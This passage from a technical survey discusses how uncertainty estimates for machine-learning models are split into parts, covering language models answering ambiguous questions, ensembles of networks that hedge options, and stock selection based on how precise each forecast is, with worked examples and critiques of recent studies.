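Low entropy usually indicates low epistemic uncertainty, but doesn't guarantee it. When a model gives one answer a probability of 95 per cent, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.07 bits if that answer is right and at least 4.3 bits if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss can't often be this confident in a wrong answer, but when it is, no measure of consistency can detect the error. Another paper titled *Position* (2026), whose subtitle describes these methods as "just unsupervised clustering", bases its whole criticism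 on such stable but wrong answers.

Both arguments hold only when there is a single right answer. If a model splits its probability evenly between metformin and sulfonylureas, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when the reference distribution has the same split and 1 bit when only metformin is right. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the output can distinguish them.

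Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If one model always answers "metformin" and another always answers "sulfonylureas", their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two models. But their average matches an even reference distribution, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero by this definition. That match may be luck, which is why Wizgall and colleagues rejected distance from the truth as a definition of epistemic uncertainty. The proof that a single output isn't enough is more convincing than the one about ensembles.

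The choice of definition also affects the scores in the table. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 1.3 bits under the study's convention of giving a missing answer a probability of 1 per cent. The figure for a model that names Elsa and Anna equally often is 0.09 bits. The near-random scores therefore show that the estimators don't detect departures from Wikipedia's frequencies, but the estimators might still detect false answers to the same questions.

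The same caution applies to models trained to follow instructions. Their entropy was close to zero for most questions, including ambiguous ones, and their average epistemic uncertainty was much higher. This is a defect for a user who wants to know the range of answers, but one who needs a single correct answer may not mind.

### Splitting the loss by intent

Some questions have several answers only because the user left something out. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who won the race?", which a model could answer immediately or after asking which race the user means. The paper calls the fully specified question behind a prompt the intent, z, and treats it as an unobserved random variable.

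Suppose a quarry has an old and a new crusher, and someone asks a model, "Will the crusher overload in the next hour?" Each crusher is equally likely to be the one meant. The true chance of an overload is 90 per cent for the old crusher and 10 per cent for the new one. Let p_z be the distribution of outcomes for one intent, p the average over intents (here 50 per cent) and q the model's forecast, say 80 per cent. For any outcome,

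−log q = −log p_z + log(p_z/p) + log(p/q)

because p_z and p cancel. Averaging over the outcomes for each intent, and then over the intents, gives

expected loss = average entropy of p_z + average KL(p_z ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term simplifies because the average of the p_z is p.

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Size | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | Entropy of 90/10, the same for both crushers | 0.47 bits | Nothing, once the intent is known |
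| Specification | Divergence of 90/10 from 50/50 | 0.53 bits | Asking which crusher |
| Epistemic | Divergence of 50/50 from 80/20 | 0.32 bits | A better model |
| Total | Average loss of the 80 per cent forecast | 1.32 bits | |

The standard split would count the first two parts together as 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, and so hide that asking the user one question would remove more than half of it. Specification uncertainty resembles the variance from an unrecorded rock type, except that the missing information is easy to request. An ideal forecaster would gain 0.53 bits from the user's answer. The actual model may gain more or less, depending on how well it answers the clarified question.

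Nobody knows p or p_z for a real question, so Vashurin and colleagues estimate them by generating several possible clarifications and giving each one to every network in an ensemble. They estimate the residual part from the average entropy of the resulting distributions, the specification part from the variation between clarifications within one network, and the epistemic part from the disagreement between networks after averaging over clarifications. With a single network, the epistemic estimate is always zero, even if the true excess loss is 0.32 bits.

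The clarifications have to come from outside the data. Questions paired with answers determine p, but the same even odds could come from one crusher that is hard to predict or from two crushers, one that always overloads and one that never does. The gauge and the load posed the same problem. In these experiments, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposed the clarifications. Proposals that are too similar make the estimate of specification uncertainty too low, and implausible ones can make it too high.

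### What generated clarifications detect

The idea comes from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They generate clarifications of a question for a single model and treat the variation between the model's answers to them as aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that if ambiguity in the question is the only source of randomness, the entropy that remains after clarification can count as epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that this fails when the outcome is random even for a clear question. In the crusher example, a perfect model would still have 0.47 bits of entropy after clarification, and treating them as epistemic would mean trying to improve a model that has no errors. The diabetes question is another such case, since several drugs remain correct however clearly the user asks.

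Vashurin and colleagues tested their version on two kinds of incomplete input. For the first, they took 1,000 questions about short passages and deleted the sentences that contained the answer. For the second, they used 1,141 ambiguous and 830 clear questions from AmbigQA. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input. The table gives the AUROC for an ensemble of five copies of a small Gemma 4 model (E4B), which differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples. The last two columns show how well each score detects wrong answers to intact inputs.

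| Score | Deleted sentences | Ambiguous questions | Errors, intact passages | Errors, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Epistemic | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Total entropy without clarifications | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The specification score was the best of the three components at finding incomplete inputs, as intended, but its advantage over ordinary entropy depended on the task. For ambiguous questions, it reached 0.60 to 0.67 across the three ensembles in the study, compared with about 0.5 for entropy. For deleted sentences, the advantage was only 0.01 to 0.05. A missing passage makes a model's answers vary, which entropy already measures, whereas a model that always assumes the same reading of an ambiguous question can give the same answer every time.

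The score's success may be partly due to GPT-5.6 Luna, which was instructed to return a clear question unchanged. If all five versions are identical, the true variation between them is zero. The score therefore partly reflects whether GPT-5.6 Luna classified the question as ambiguous, and it would be useful to compare the score with a direct yes-or-no judgement from GPT-5.6 Luna.

A more serious problem appears in the error columns, where the residual estimate was the best of the three components at detecting errors on AmbigQA's clear questions. These questions have a single right answer, so their true residual aleatoric uncertainty should be close to zero. The estimate must therefore largely reflect what the models haven't learned, just as the variance output of the amplitude networks absorbed misfit when the data contained no noise. The name "aleatoric" is right for the term in the formula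 but misleading for this estimate. Someone who took the name literally would decline to answer when a better model could have helped. Ordinary entropy without any clarifications also detected errors better than the residual score in all six comparisons.

### Clarifying the question or showing an earlier answer

Generating clarifications can also improve answers. For an ensemble of four different models, averaging over the clarified versions raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 32 to 40 per cent. But accuracy on clear questions also rose, from 36 to 43 per cent, so some of the gain probably came from facts that GPT-5.6 Luna added. When the sentences containing the answer were missing from the passage, accuracy fell from 92 to 36 per cent, and replacing them with plausible invented sentences raised it only to 47 per cent. A user who had the original passage could have supplied it. These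 experiments didn't ask any users, so they measure how well the method recognizes that it should ask, but not how much a reply would help.

The second remedy, repeated prompting, leaves the question unchanged. Yadkori and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for questions with several right answers. The software adds an earlier answer to the prompt and asks the question again. The added answer should have little effect on a model that has learned the subject, but a model that is guessing may repeat it.

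Suppose a model names metformin and sulfonylureas equally often, whichever of them the prompt mentions. The first answer then gives no information about the second, so their mutual information is zero. If the model names the drug mentioned in the prompt 90 per cent of the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. When asked once, both models give answers with an entropy of 1 bit, so the test adds information that a single output distribution lacks, and in principle the impossibility proof need not apply to it.

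Repeated prompting assumes that only ignorance makes a model change its answer. Tomov and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, citing research on conflicts between a model's training and its prompt. A model may repeat a suggestion simply because the prompt contains it, or stick to a mistake that it learned firmly. In their tests, repeated prompting did little better than semantic entropy on MAQA*. For the three models without instruction training, it scored 0.53 to 0.60, while semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.59. On AmbigQA*, it did no better than semantic entropy.

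The two methods differ more in the computation they need than in their results. As tested, both need the probability that a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. The table shows the number of answers and additional probability calculations ("scorings") for one question.

| Method | Access needed | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities of the model's own answers | 30 answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
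| Repeated prompting | Probabilities of any given text | 10 answers and up to 100 scorings |
| Clarifications, one model | The same, plus a model that writes clarifications | 5 clarifications, 50 answers and up to 250 scorings |
| Clarifications, four models | The same for all four | 5 clarifications, 200 answers and up to 4,000 scorings |

The four-model version is hard to justify if the aim is only to decide when to ask the user. When Vashurin and colleagues analysed each model separately, the specification score still reached 0.77 to 0.78 for deleted sentences and 0.55 to 0.64 for ambiguous questions. An engineer without access to probabilities could get a rougher estimate by counting how often each answer occurs.

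The two methods address different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Clarification identifies questions that the user can complete, while repeated prompting is meant for complete questions that still have several answers. The evidence so far doesn't support relying on repeated prompting for those questions.

### What counts as unfamiliar text

Of the three sources of error, the stochastic target carries over best from measurements to text, since a question with several valid answers clearly corresponds to a load that varies at fixed settings. Noise has counterparts in false statements in the training text and typing errors in a prompt, but none of these methods estimates it separately. An incomplete prompt is closer to a missing sensor than to noise in this sense, because it lacks information but contains nothing wrong.

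Of the three categories, out-of-support inputs are the hardest to identify for language models. A quarry can list the speeds in its records, but developers of language models rarely publish their training data, and the data is so large that it is hard to name a subject it leaves out. Checking whether a prompt's exact wording is new doesn't help either, since almost every long prompt is new and most are easy. Vashurin and colleagues thought it so unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a language model that they tested their epistemic term on image classifiers instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, divide uncertainty into input, reasoning, parameter and prediction uncertainty, with no separate category for unfamiliar inputs.

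One substitute is to count how often a fact appears in a public collection. Tomov and colleagues found that the models matched the reference distributions better when the question and its answers appeared together more often in Wikipedia. For factual questions, support can therefore be usefully defined as a matter of degree. But Tomov and colleagues had to discard every question with an answer that never appeared, so their benchmark contains no clear example of a fact outside the counted data. Counting also doesn't work for tasks such as writing a program, where no single sentence contains the answer.

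Estimating a model's uncertainty from a guess at its training data can bias the result. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) trained a classifier on messages from twenty online discussion groups. They then estimated its uncertainty several times, each time using only the messages on one broad topic in place of the full training data. Compared with an estimate based on all the data, each of these estimates was lowest for the topic it had used. An engineer who used a medical collection as a stand-in for a language model's training data might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was reliable on medicine.

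Grünefeld and colleagues avoid the guess by treating all parameters as equally uncertain and independent. Their epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how much small changes in the parameters would change the probability of the answer. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but requires access to the parameters. Combined with an aleatoric estimate, it detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, and was close to chance on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy works best. An operator can't use the method to determine whether the training data covered a question.

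## Hedging an option with five networks

When a bank sells an option on a stock, hedging software calculates how much of that stock the bank should hold. The software's developers usually know exactly what data their networks were trained on, because they simulate it themselves. They can train five networks separately to calculate the holding and use the differences between the results as an indicator of confidence.

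A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. Suppose a bank sells a six-month call with a strike of 100 on a share that now costs 100. If the share ends at 120, the bank owes the buyer 20. If it ends below 100, the bank owes nothing. The bank can hedge, or offset much of this risk, by holding part of a share, which gains value as the debt grows.

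The standard formula for the holding is the Black–Scholes delta. With an interest rate of zero, it is

delta = N(d), where d = [ln(S/K) + ½σ²τ] / (σ√τ)

S is the share price, K the strike, τ the time left in years and σ the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. With a volatility of 20 per cent, the bank starts with 0.53 shares. If the share price is 105 with three months left, delta rises to 0.70, because the buyer has become more likely to use the option.

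If volatility were constant and the bank could trade continuously at no cost, following delta would remove all of its risk. In reality, volatility changes, the bank trades at intervals and each trade costs money, so it may do better to skip small adjustments. Under a rule that Whalley and Wilmott published in 1997, the bank leaves its holding alone while it lies within a band around delta, and otherwise moves it only to the nearest edge of the band.

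### What the network minimizes

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, let a network choose the holding instead. Leaving out the price that the buyer paid for the option, the bank's profit or loss is

Σ δₜ(Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − Σ c Sₜ|δₜ − δₜ₋₁| − max(S_T − K, 0)

where δₜ is the holding at step t, c the cost of trading and S_T the final share price. The three parts are the gains on the shares, the trading costs and the payment to the buyer. No record contains a correct holding to learn from. Training runs the network along many simulated price paths, calculates the final profit or loss on each, and adjusts the parameters to lower a risk measure of the results.

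The entropic risk measure is (1/a) log E[exp(−a × profit)], where a sets the aversion to risk. For small a, it is roughly the average loss plus a/2 times the variance (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026, *Distributional Deep Hedging*). Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall and called the tail loss below, is the average result in the worst cases, here the worst 5 per cent.

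### Five networks in a simulated market

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Hedging*, Poddar (2026) trained five recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. At each of 126 steps over six months, a network receives the share price relative to the strike, the time left, the current volatility and its previous holding, and returns the next holding. Trading costs 0.05 per cent of the amount traded.

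The simulated prices come from the Heston model, in which volatility is random but tends to return to a long-run level, here 20 per cent. In the main version, the square of volatility has a correlation of −0.7 with the share price, so volatility tends to rise when the share price falls. Each network started from different random parameters and trained on its own simulated paths, with 20,000 new paths in each of 500 rounds. All five minimized the entropic measure with a = 1. The confidence indicator is the standard deviation of the five networks' holdings at each step.

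Poddar then compared the average of the five networks' holdings with the Black–Scholes delta on new paths, sorted into fifths by how much the networks disagreed. The average did better than the delta on about 80 per cent of paths in the fifth with the least disagreement, 65 per cent in the middle fifth, 44 per cent in the next and 19 per cent in the fifth with the most disagreement. Over all paths, it did better on 57 per cent.

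Those percentages overstate what a trader could have known, because Poddar sorted the paths by the networks' average disagreement over all 126 steps, which nobody can calculate until the option expires. A fairer test would compare the disagreement up to some date with the results after that date.

### One hedging decision

Poddar's blend combines the two hedges at every step:

holding = (1 − w) × average of the networks + w × delta

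w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × disagreement)))

Poddar fitted β₀ and β₁ on 7,000 paths to minimize the tail loss, and obtained 0.92 and 0.67. Because β₁ is positive, the weight w on the formula rises with disagreement.

When the share price is 105 and the option has three months left, delta is 0.70. Suppose the five networks output holdings of 0.52, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.68. Their average is 0.60. The squared distances from the average sum to 0.0136, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a disagreement of 0.058. The weight on delta is then 72.3 per cent, and the blended holding is 0.277 × 0.60 + 0.723 × 0.70 = 0.672 shares.

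If all five networks had proposed exactly 0.60, the weight would have been 71.5 per cent and the holding would still have been 0.672 shares to three decimals. Their disagreement therefore has practically no effect on the position. Poddar reports that the weight stayed between 71 and 73 per cent across all test paths.

Fitting the blend to the entropic measure instead gave a weight on delta of only 4 to 9 per cent, and greater disagreement lowered it further. Greater disagreement therefore shifted the position in opposite directions under the two risk measures.

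### Why the blend reduced the tail loss

The table gives the results on 3,000 held-out paths, for a share that starts at 100.

| Strategy | Average loss | Standard deviation | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five networks | 5.33 | 2.83 | 11.55 |
| Black–Scholes delta | 5.51 | 1.37 | 8.75 |
| Whalley–Wilmott band | 5.32 | 2.08 | 10.37 |
| Blend | 5.45 | 1.38 | 8.34 |

Most of each average loss is the payment to the buyer, which the price of the option would roughly cover. The networks lose less on average than delta because they trade about a quarter as much, but their worst losses are much larger. The blend's tail loss is 0.41 lower than delta's, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.28 to 0.56.

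Since the weight hardly moves, the gain must come almost entirely from mixing two different hedges in fixed proportions. Buehler and colleagues require a risk measure to reward diversification, so a fixed mixture can't have more risk than the weighted average of its parts. Here that limit is 0.72 × 8.75 + 0.28 × 11.55 = 9.5, and the blend's risk was lower still because the two hedges often err on different paths. Poddar found further evidence in a market with more erratic volatility, where giving the formula the true current volatility brought its holdings closer to the networks' and raised the blend's tail loss from 9.87 to 10.39.

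Poddar argues that the disagreement still helps set the overall level of the blend. It is hard to see why, since a bank could fit a single constant weight without calculating the disagreement.

The same rule about mixtures casts doubt on another of the study's results. Individually, the five networks had tail losses of 10.0 to 12.4, or 10.8 on average, while the average of their holdings had a tail loss of 11.6 and a larger average loss than any single network. Poddar attributes this to the many partial adjustments that averaging produces, each of which costs money. But averaging can only lower the costs in the formula above. If one network buys 0.1 shares and another sells 0.1, for example, their average doesn't trade. On the same paths, the averaged holding can't do worse than the networks do on average, so the two sets of figures probably come from different paths or different calculations.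 Poddar's advice to use an ensemble for its disagreement and not for its average holding therefore needs better evidence.

The blend's larger advantage over the Whalley–Wilmott band, about 2 in this market, also says little. The half-width of the band is

(3cΓ²S / 2a)^(1/3)

where Γ is the rate at which delta changes with the share price. With a = 1 and the initial share price set to 1, as in the study, the half-width starts at 0.18, so the bank could hold anything between 0.35 and 0.71 shares without trading. Poddar blames the band's poor tail loss on its assumption of constant volatility, but such a low aversion to risk would produce wide bands and large losses in any market. With a = 60, the half-width would start at 0.05.

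### Disagreement about an action

The forecasting ensembles in earlier sections predicted an outcome, such as the load on a shaft, whereas these five networks output how many shares to hold. The spread of these holdings does not measure market risk. Even if all five networks output 0.60 shares, the share price can still crash the next day, and the bank will lose just as much as if the outputs had varied around the same average. Estimating market risk requires the distribution of the profit or loss, which Cherrat and colleagues train a network to learn.

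In Poddar's main market, the two even tended to move in opposite directions. The networks disagreed less on paths with high volatility (a correlation of −0.41) and more on paths where the share ended far above the strike (+0.73). They disagreed most when such an option was close to expiry, even though little about its outcome was then uncertain. With the share at 120 and a month left, for example, delta is above 0.99 and the buyer will almost certainly use the option.

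Poddar attributes this to a shortage of examples, since few simulated paths rise that far. If that is right, the disagreement is a sign that the inputs are almost outside the range covered by the training distribution. But each network trained on 10 million paths, so even an event with a 1 per cent probability occurred about 100,000 times.

The training objective could also explain the disagreement. Suppose a network holds 0.1 shares too few for the whole six months. With the initial share price set to 1, the share's variance over that time is about 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02, so the mistake adds roughly 0.1² × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the variance of the result. With a = 1, this raises the entropic measure by only 0.0001, or 1 basis point. Following delta closely costs 16 basis points more in trading than the networks' strategy. Very different holdings therefore score almost equally well, and training does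 little to bring the networks together. If this is right, raising a would reduce both the disagreement and the tail losses without any new examples, so the size of the disagreement would not measure a lack of knowledge about the market.

Disagreement may also predict poor results mainly because it follows the share price, which the bank can already see. Comparing paths with the same share price would show whether disagreement improves the prediction.

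### Changed markets and real prices

Poddar repeated the whole procedure in two other simulated markets.

| | Main market | More erratic volatility | Weaker correlation (−0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks beat delta, most agreement | 81% | 81% | 13% |
| Networks beat delta, least agreement | 14% | 30% | 89% |
| Average weight on delta | 72% | 53% | 65% |
| Tail loss of delta | 8.75 | 10.67 | 9.84 |
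| Tail loss of the blend | 8.34 | 9.87 | 9.49 |

(The study gives both 14 and 19 per cent for the main market's last fifth.) The blend reduced the tail loss everywhere, but with the weaker correlation the indicator reversed, and the networks did best where they disagreed most. The fitted β₁ changed sign, from 0.67 to −0.67. Poddar presents this as a strength because the user needn't know the direction in advance, but the fit can give the right direction only if the simulated paths resemble the market in which the bank will trade.

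Poddar trained new networks and fitted a new blend for each of the three markets, so the experiments don't test what happens when the networks are trained in one market and trade in another. Five networks trained on the same simulator share its assumptions, including the absence of sudden price jumps, so they can agree closely on a holding that is wrong for the real market.

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways training paths can misrepresent the next period: old paths may be out of date, the mix of paths may be wrong, and future paths may look unlike any of them. The method gives recent paths more weight, then trains the network against deliberately unfavourable changes to the mix and to the paths. In simulated markets whose behaviour changes over time, training against both kinds of change together helped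 most. The earlier *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) also reports better results under changed market models and includes some tests on real data. These methods are meant to make the hedge less sensitive to a wrong simulator, but they give the user no warning when the simulator is wrong.

Hedging networks have a mixed record on real prices. In *Deep kernel hedging* (2026), an ordinary hedging network for ten-day calls on the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, had a tail loss of 1.06 per cent of the index level, compared with 1.41 per cent for Black–Scholes. But in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, Kumar (2026) found that three networks hedging Bitcoin options had larger average and tail losses than delta and the Whalley–Wilmott band. The networks traded at about 20 of 24 hourly steps, while the band, with a = 60, traded 2.5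 times. Kumar had only 8,922 training episodes and 16 separate test days, so the results are weak evidence against hedging networks in general, but they do suggest that such networks don't easily learn when not to trade. *No-Transaction Band Network* (2021) addresses this by building a no-transaction band into the network.

Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, tested networks on S&P 500 options from 2015 to 2023, training on earlier years each time and assuming no trading costs. The networks hedged slightly less than delta every year. Hedging less works when volatility rises as the index falls, because higher volatility supports the price of the call. It significantly reduced the variance of losses in seven of the nine years. In 2022, however, the networks did worse than delta on the daily losses they were trained to minimize, and in 2023 the overall variance of their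 results was higher than delta's.

Neither Kumar nor Zernikov used disagreement as a confidence indicator, but Zernikov's data are relevant to Poddar's reversal. In 2023, the correlation between index returns and changes in the volatility implied by option prices was only −0.08. The link between prices and volatility can therefore almost disappear for a year, although this correlation isn't quite the same quantity as the one in the Heston model. A bank that had learned from simulations at −0.7 to trust its networks when they agree might have trusted them at the wrong times that year.

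## Choosing stocks by the precision of the forecast

An investor who picks stocks needs to know whether a share price will rise, unlike a bank that hedges an option. This is hard to forecast because nearly all of the variation in a share's monthly return is random. Investors usually forecast the excess return, which is the part above what a safe asset such as a short-term government bond pays. The expected return is the average excess return, given what the investor knows beforehand.

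Suppose a network forecasts an expected return of 1 per cent for a stock next month, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Actual returns scatter around the true expected return with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Quantity | Variance | Standard deviation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 1 point | −1 to 3 per cent |
| Return next month | 1 + 100 | 10.05 points | −19 to 21 per cent |

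Model uncertainty makes up only 1 per cent of the variance of next month's return. Halving the standard error would halve the interval for the expected return but narrow the interval for the realised return by less than half a per cent.

The standard error still matters to an investor who chooses among many shares every month. Allena (2022), in *Confident Risk Premiums and Investments using Machine Learning Uncertainties*, explains this with two shares whose true expected returns differ by D. The investor buys the share with the higher forecast and shorts the other, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If the forecasts have independent bell-curve errors with standard deviation s, the expected gain is

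D × [2N(D / (√2 s)) − 1]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the formula for delta. If D is 1 point, the expected gain is 0.84 points at s = 0.5, 0.52 at s = 1 and 0.28 at s = 2. The 10-point scatter doesn't appear in the formula because it averages to zero, whereas imprecise forecasts make the investor buy the wrong share more often.

### Why more shares barely help

*The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues, 2025) derives a standard error for a network's forecast of a stock's expected return. The network learns one function from the records of all stocks in all past months. These records aren't independent, because a market crash affects most stocks at once.

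Suppose the variance of 100 consists of 36 from shocks that hit all shares equally and 64 from each share's own news. An analyst averages the returns of 500 shares over 240 months. The shared shocks contribute 36/240 = 0.15 to the variance of this average, and the shares' own news contributes 64/120,000 = 0.0005. The standard error is therefore 0.39 points. Treating all 120,000 records as independent would give 0.03 points, which is thirteen times too small. To reduce the true error much, the analyst would need more months rather than more shares.

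Liao and colleagues prove that the same holds for a network. As the number of months grows, the error of its forecast comes almost entirely from shared shocks, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of months. They also prove that a much simpler regression on sine and cosine curves has the same standard error. They therefore keep the network's forecast and calculate its standard error from the regression, whose forecast is a weighted sum of past returns. If h is the weight on one share's return in one month and e is the regression's error for that record, then

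standard error² = sum over months of (sum over shares of h × e)²

Adding up the errors within a month before squaring the total accounts for the shared shocks. If two equally weighted stocks both have an error of 3, the squared sum is 36, while the sum of the squares is 18.

The second method, a bootstrap, trains the network on altered copies of the data. For each copy, the software draws one random number per month from a bell curve and multiplies that month's errors by it. It adds the results to the network's predictions to get artificial returns, then trains the existing network for ten more passes over the data instead of starting again. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives the interval. In simulations with 500 shares and 240 months, both methods estimated the uncertainty well. A version that drew a separate random number for every share greatly underestimated it.

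The proof assumes that the network isn't too complex for the data and that its bias, or systematic misfit, vanishes as the data grow. The standard error therefore leaves out any remaining bias, as do the formulas for ensembles. The theory also assumes that the relation between a firm's characteristics and its expected return stays constant. If the relation changes, more data from the old period narrow the interval around a value that no longer applies.

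### An investor who avoids uncertainty

An investor who ignores estimation error and weighs the expected return m against the variance v would put a share m/(γv) of the money into a single stock, where γ measures the aversion to risk. Liao and colleagues compare this with an investor who assumes the worst expected return inside a confidence interval m ± q. For a purchase, the worst case is m − q, so the holding becomes

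(m − q) / (γv), or zero if q is larger than m

For a stock with a negative forecast, the rule works the same way for short positions.

In the example, m is 0.01 and v is 0.10² = 0.01. With γ = 2, the first investor holds 50 per cent in the stock. The second holds 34 per cent with a 25 per cent interval, 16 per cent with a 50 per cent interval, and nothing with a 75 per cent interval. The two kinds of uncertainty affect the holding differently. Doubling the stock's volatility cuts the holding to a quarter, while doubling the standard error can cut it to zero.

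With many stocks, the same reasoning leads to a penalty of q per unit of each stock held. This is the lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

Liao and colleagues tested the rule on American stocks from 1983 to 2021, each year retraining a network that took 123 firm characteristics as inputs. They used the largest firms with at least 240 months of history. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios, which are the average excess return divided by its standard deviation.

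| Portfolio | Stocks left out (median) | 500 firms | 750 firms | 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores estimation error | None | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 25 per cent interval | 37–39% | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| 50 per cent interval | 69–71% | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 75 per cent interval | 89–90% | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Narrow intervals helped in all six cases, but the 75 per cent interval did worse in all three of its cases than ignoring the standard error. The usual 95 per cent interval would leave out even more stocks. The standard error seems useful for deciding how much to shrink each holding, but the theory doesn't determine the best confidence level.

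A second test considered a fund that can't short stocks. The fund bought up to K stocks with the highest forecasts, but only those whose forecasts were significantly above zero. Testing 3,000 stocks with true expected returns of zero at the 5 per cent level would wrongly select about 150, so Liao and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false selections. With the smallest quarter of firms excluded, the Sharpe ratio for K = 500 was 1.10, compared with 0.93 for buying the 500 stocks with the highest forecasts regardless of significance.

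This comparison may overstate the value of precision. The fund's best and worst months were identical for K = 200 and K = 500, which suggests that fewer than 200 stocks passed the test in those months. A fund that holds fewer stocks with higher forecasts would probably earn more regardless of how precise those forecasts were.

### Trading only on precise forecasts

Allena controls for this effect. The study estimates standard errors from 100 dropout passes. Each pass switches off the same units for all stocks, so errors shared between stocks remain shared. The spread between passes measures uncertainty about the expected return. To get the uncertainty of the return itself, Allena would add the average squared error on validation data.

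The usual strategy buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorts the tenth with the lowest. Allena's "confident" version keeps only the tenth of each group with the most precise forecasts, where precision is the size of the forecast divided by its standard error. The tests cover 1987 to 2016, with more than 6,000 stocks in an average month. One set of tests weights the stocks equally, and the other weights them by the firm's market value.

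| Stocks traded | Monthly return, equal weights | Sharpe ratio | Monthly return, value weights | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both extreme tenths | 2.52% | 1.50 | 1.48% | 0.90 |
| Same average forecast as the confident version | 3.07% | 1.58 | 1.73% | 0.90 |
| Most precise forecasts | 3.61% | 1.75 | 2.21% | 1.09 |
| Least precise forecasts | 2.35% | 1.18 | 1.31% | 0.55 |

The second row is the fair comparison because dividing the forecast by its standard error also favours large forecasts. Half of the gain with equal weights disappears once the average forecasts match. The remaining half is good evidence that precision matters. With value weights, the remaining difference in returns is less certain (p = 0.086).

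More precise forecasts were also more accurate. In the least precise tenth of all stocks, the forecasts removed 0.81 per cent of the squared error that a forecast of zero would make, compared with 2.21 per cent in the most precise tenth. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a forecast close to zero can't improve much on zero. But Allena reports that the study's main conclusions also hold when the standard error alone measures precision.

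The same selection did not help a linear model with 15 characteristics. With equal weights, the model's Sharpe ratio was 1.41 before the selection and 1.42 after. Allena's explanation is that a simple model's errors come mostly from misspecification, which its standard errors don't include.

### Volatility clustering

Large price movements, up or down, tend to follow other large movements, and calm days tend to follow calm days, a pattern called volatility clustering. The variance of the random part of a return therefore changes over time. A common method estimates tomorrow's variance as 94 per cent of the estimate for today plus 6 per cent of today's squared return. If a share normally moves by 1 per cent a day and then falls by 5 per cent, the estimate rises from 1 to 0.94 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, which corresponds to a daily movement of about 1.6 per cent.

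An interval for returns that assumes constant volatility will be wrong at predictable times. A 95 per cent interval based on a monthly standard deviation of 10 points contains only about two thirds of returns when the true standard deviation is 20 points, and more than 99 per cent when it is 7. These errors can offset each other in the average coverage. Allena's method has this weakness because it uses a single figure for the random variance. Liao and colleagues' intervals handle changing volatility better because both of their methods use each month's own errors. However, these intervals cover only the expected return.

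Volatility and model uncertainty can also rise together. Allena's standard errors averaged 1.06 points over the whole period and 2.31 points in crises, and their correlation with market volatility was 0.38. Allena attributes the increase in crises to inputs that lie far from their usual values. When Allena selected stocks by the past volatility of their returns instead of by standard error, the strategy did worse than trading both extreme tenths.

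### What the inputs cannot reveal

A forecasting rule can also stop working while the market stays calm. Suppose shares that rose one year have tended to keep rising the next, and this pattern then reverses. The list of last year's winners looks the same as before, just as the crusher's readings did when its bearing wore out.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a limit on detecting such a change. A regime here is a period in which the relation between inputs and returns stays the same. The detector receives an uncertainty score for every stock on one date and has to decide between the old regime and the new one. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two regimes' inputs, which is the largest difference in probability that any event concerning the inputs can have between them. Then

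balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates in the two regimes. If the detector raises an alarm with probability a in the old regime and b in the new one, its balanced accuracy is ½((1 − a) + b), or ½(1 + b − a). The scores depend only on the inputs, so the alarms do too, and b − a can't exceed δ. If δ is 0.2, no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 60 per cent. If the inputs have the same distribution in both regimes, δ is zero and every detector has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as guessing. This limit applies to both an ensemble's disagreement and novelty scores such as those from random network distillation.

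Sanderink acknowledges that researchers who study changing data streams already knew this basic limit, and adds that averaging over many stocks helps less than one might expect even when the inputs change. If the scores of 84 stocks have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, their average is only as precise as the average for about three independent stocks.

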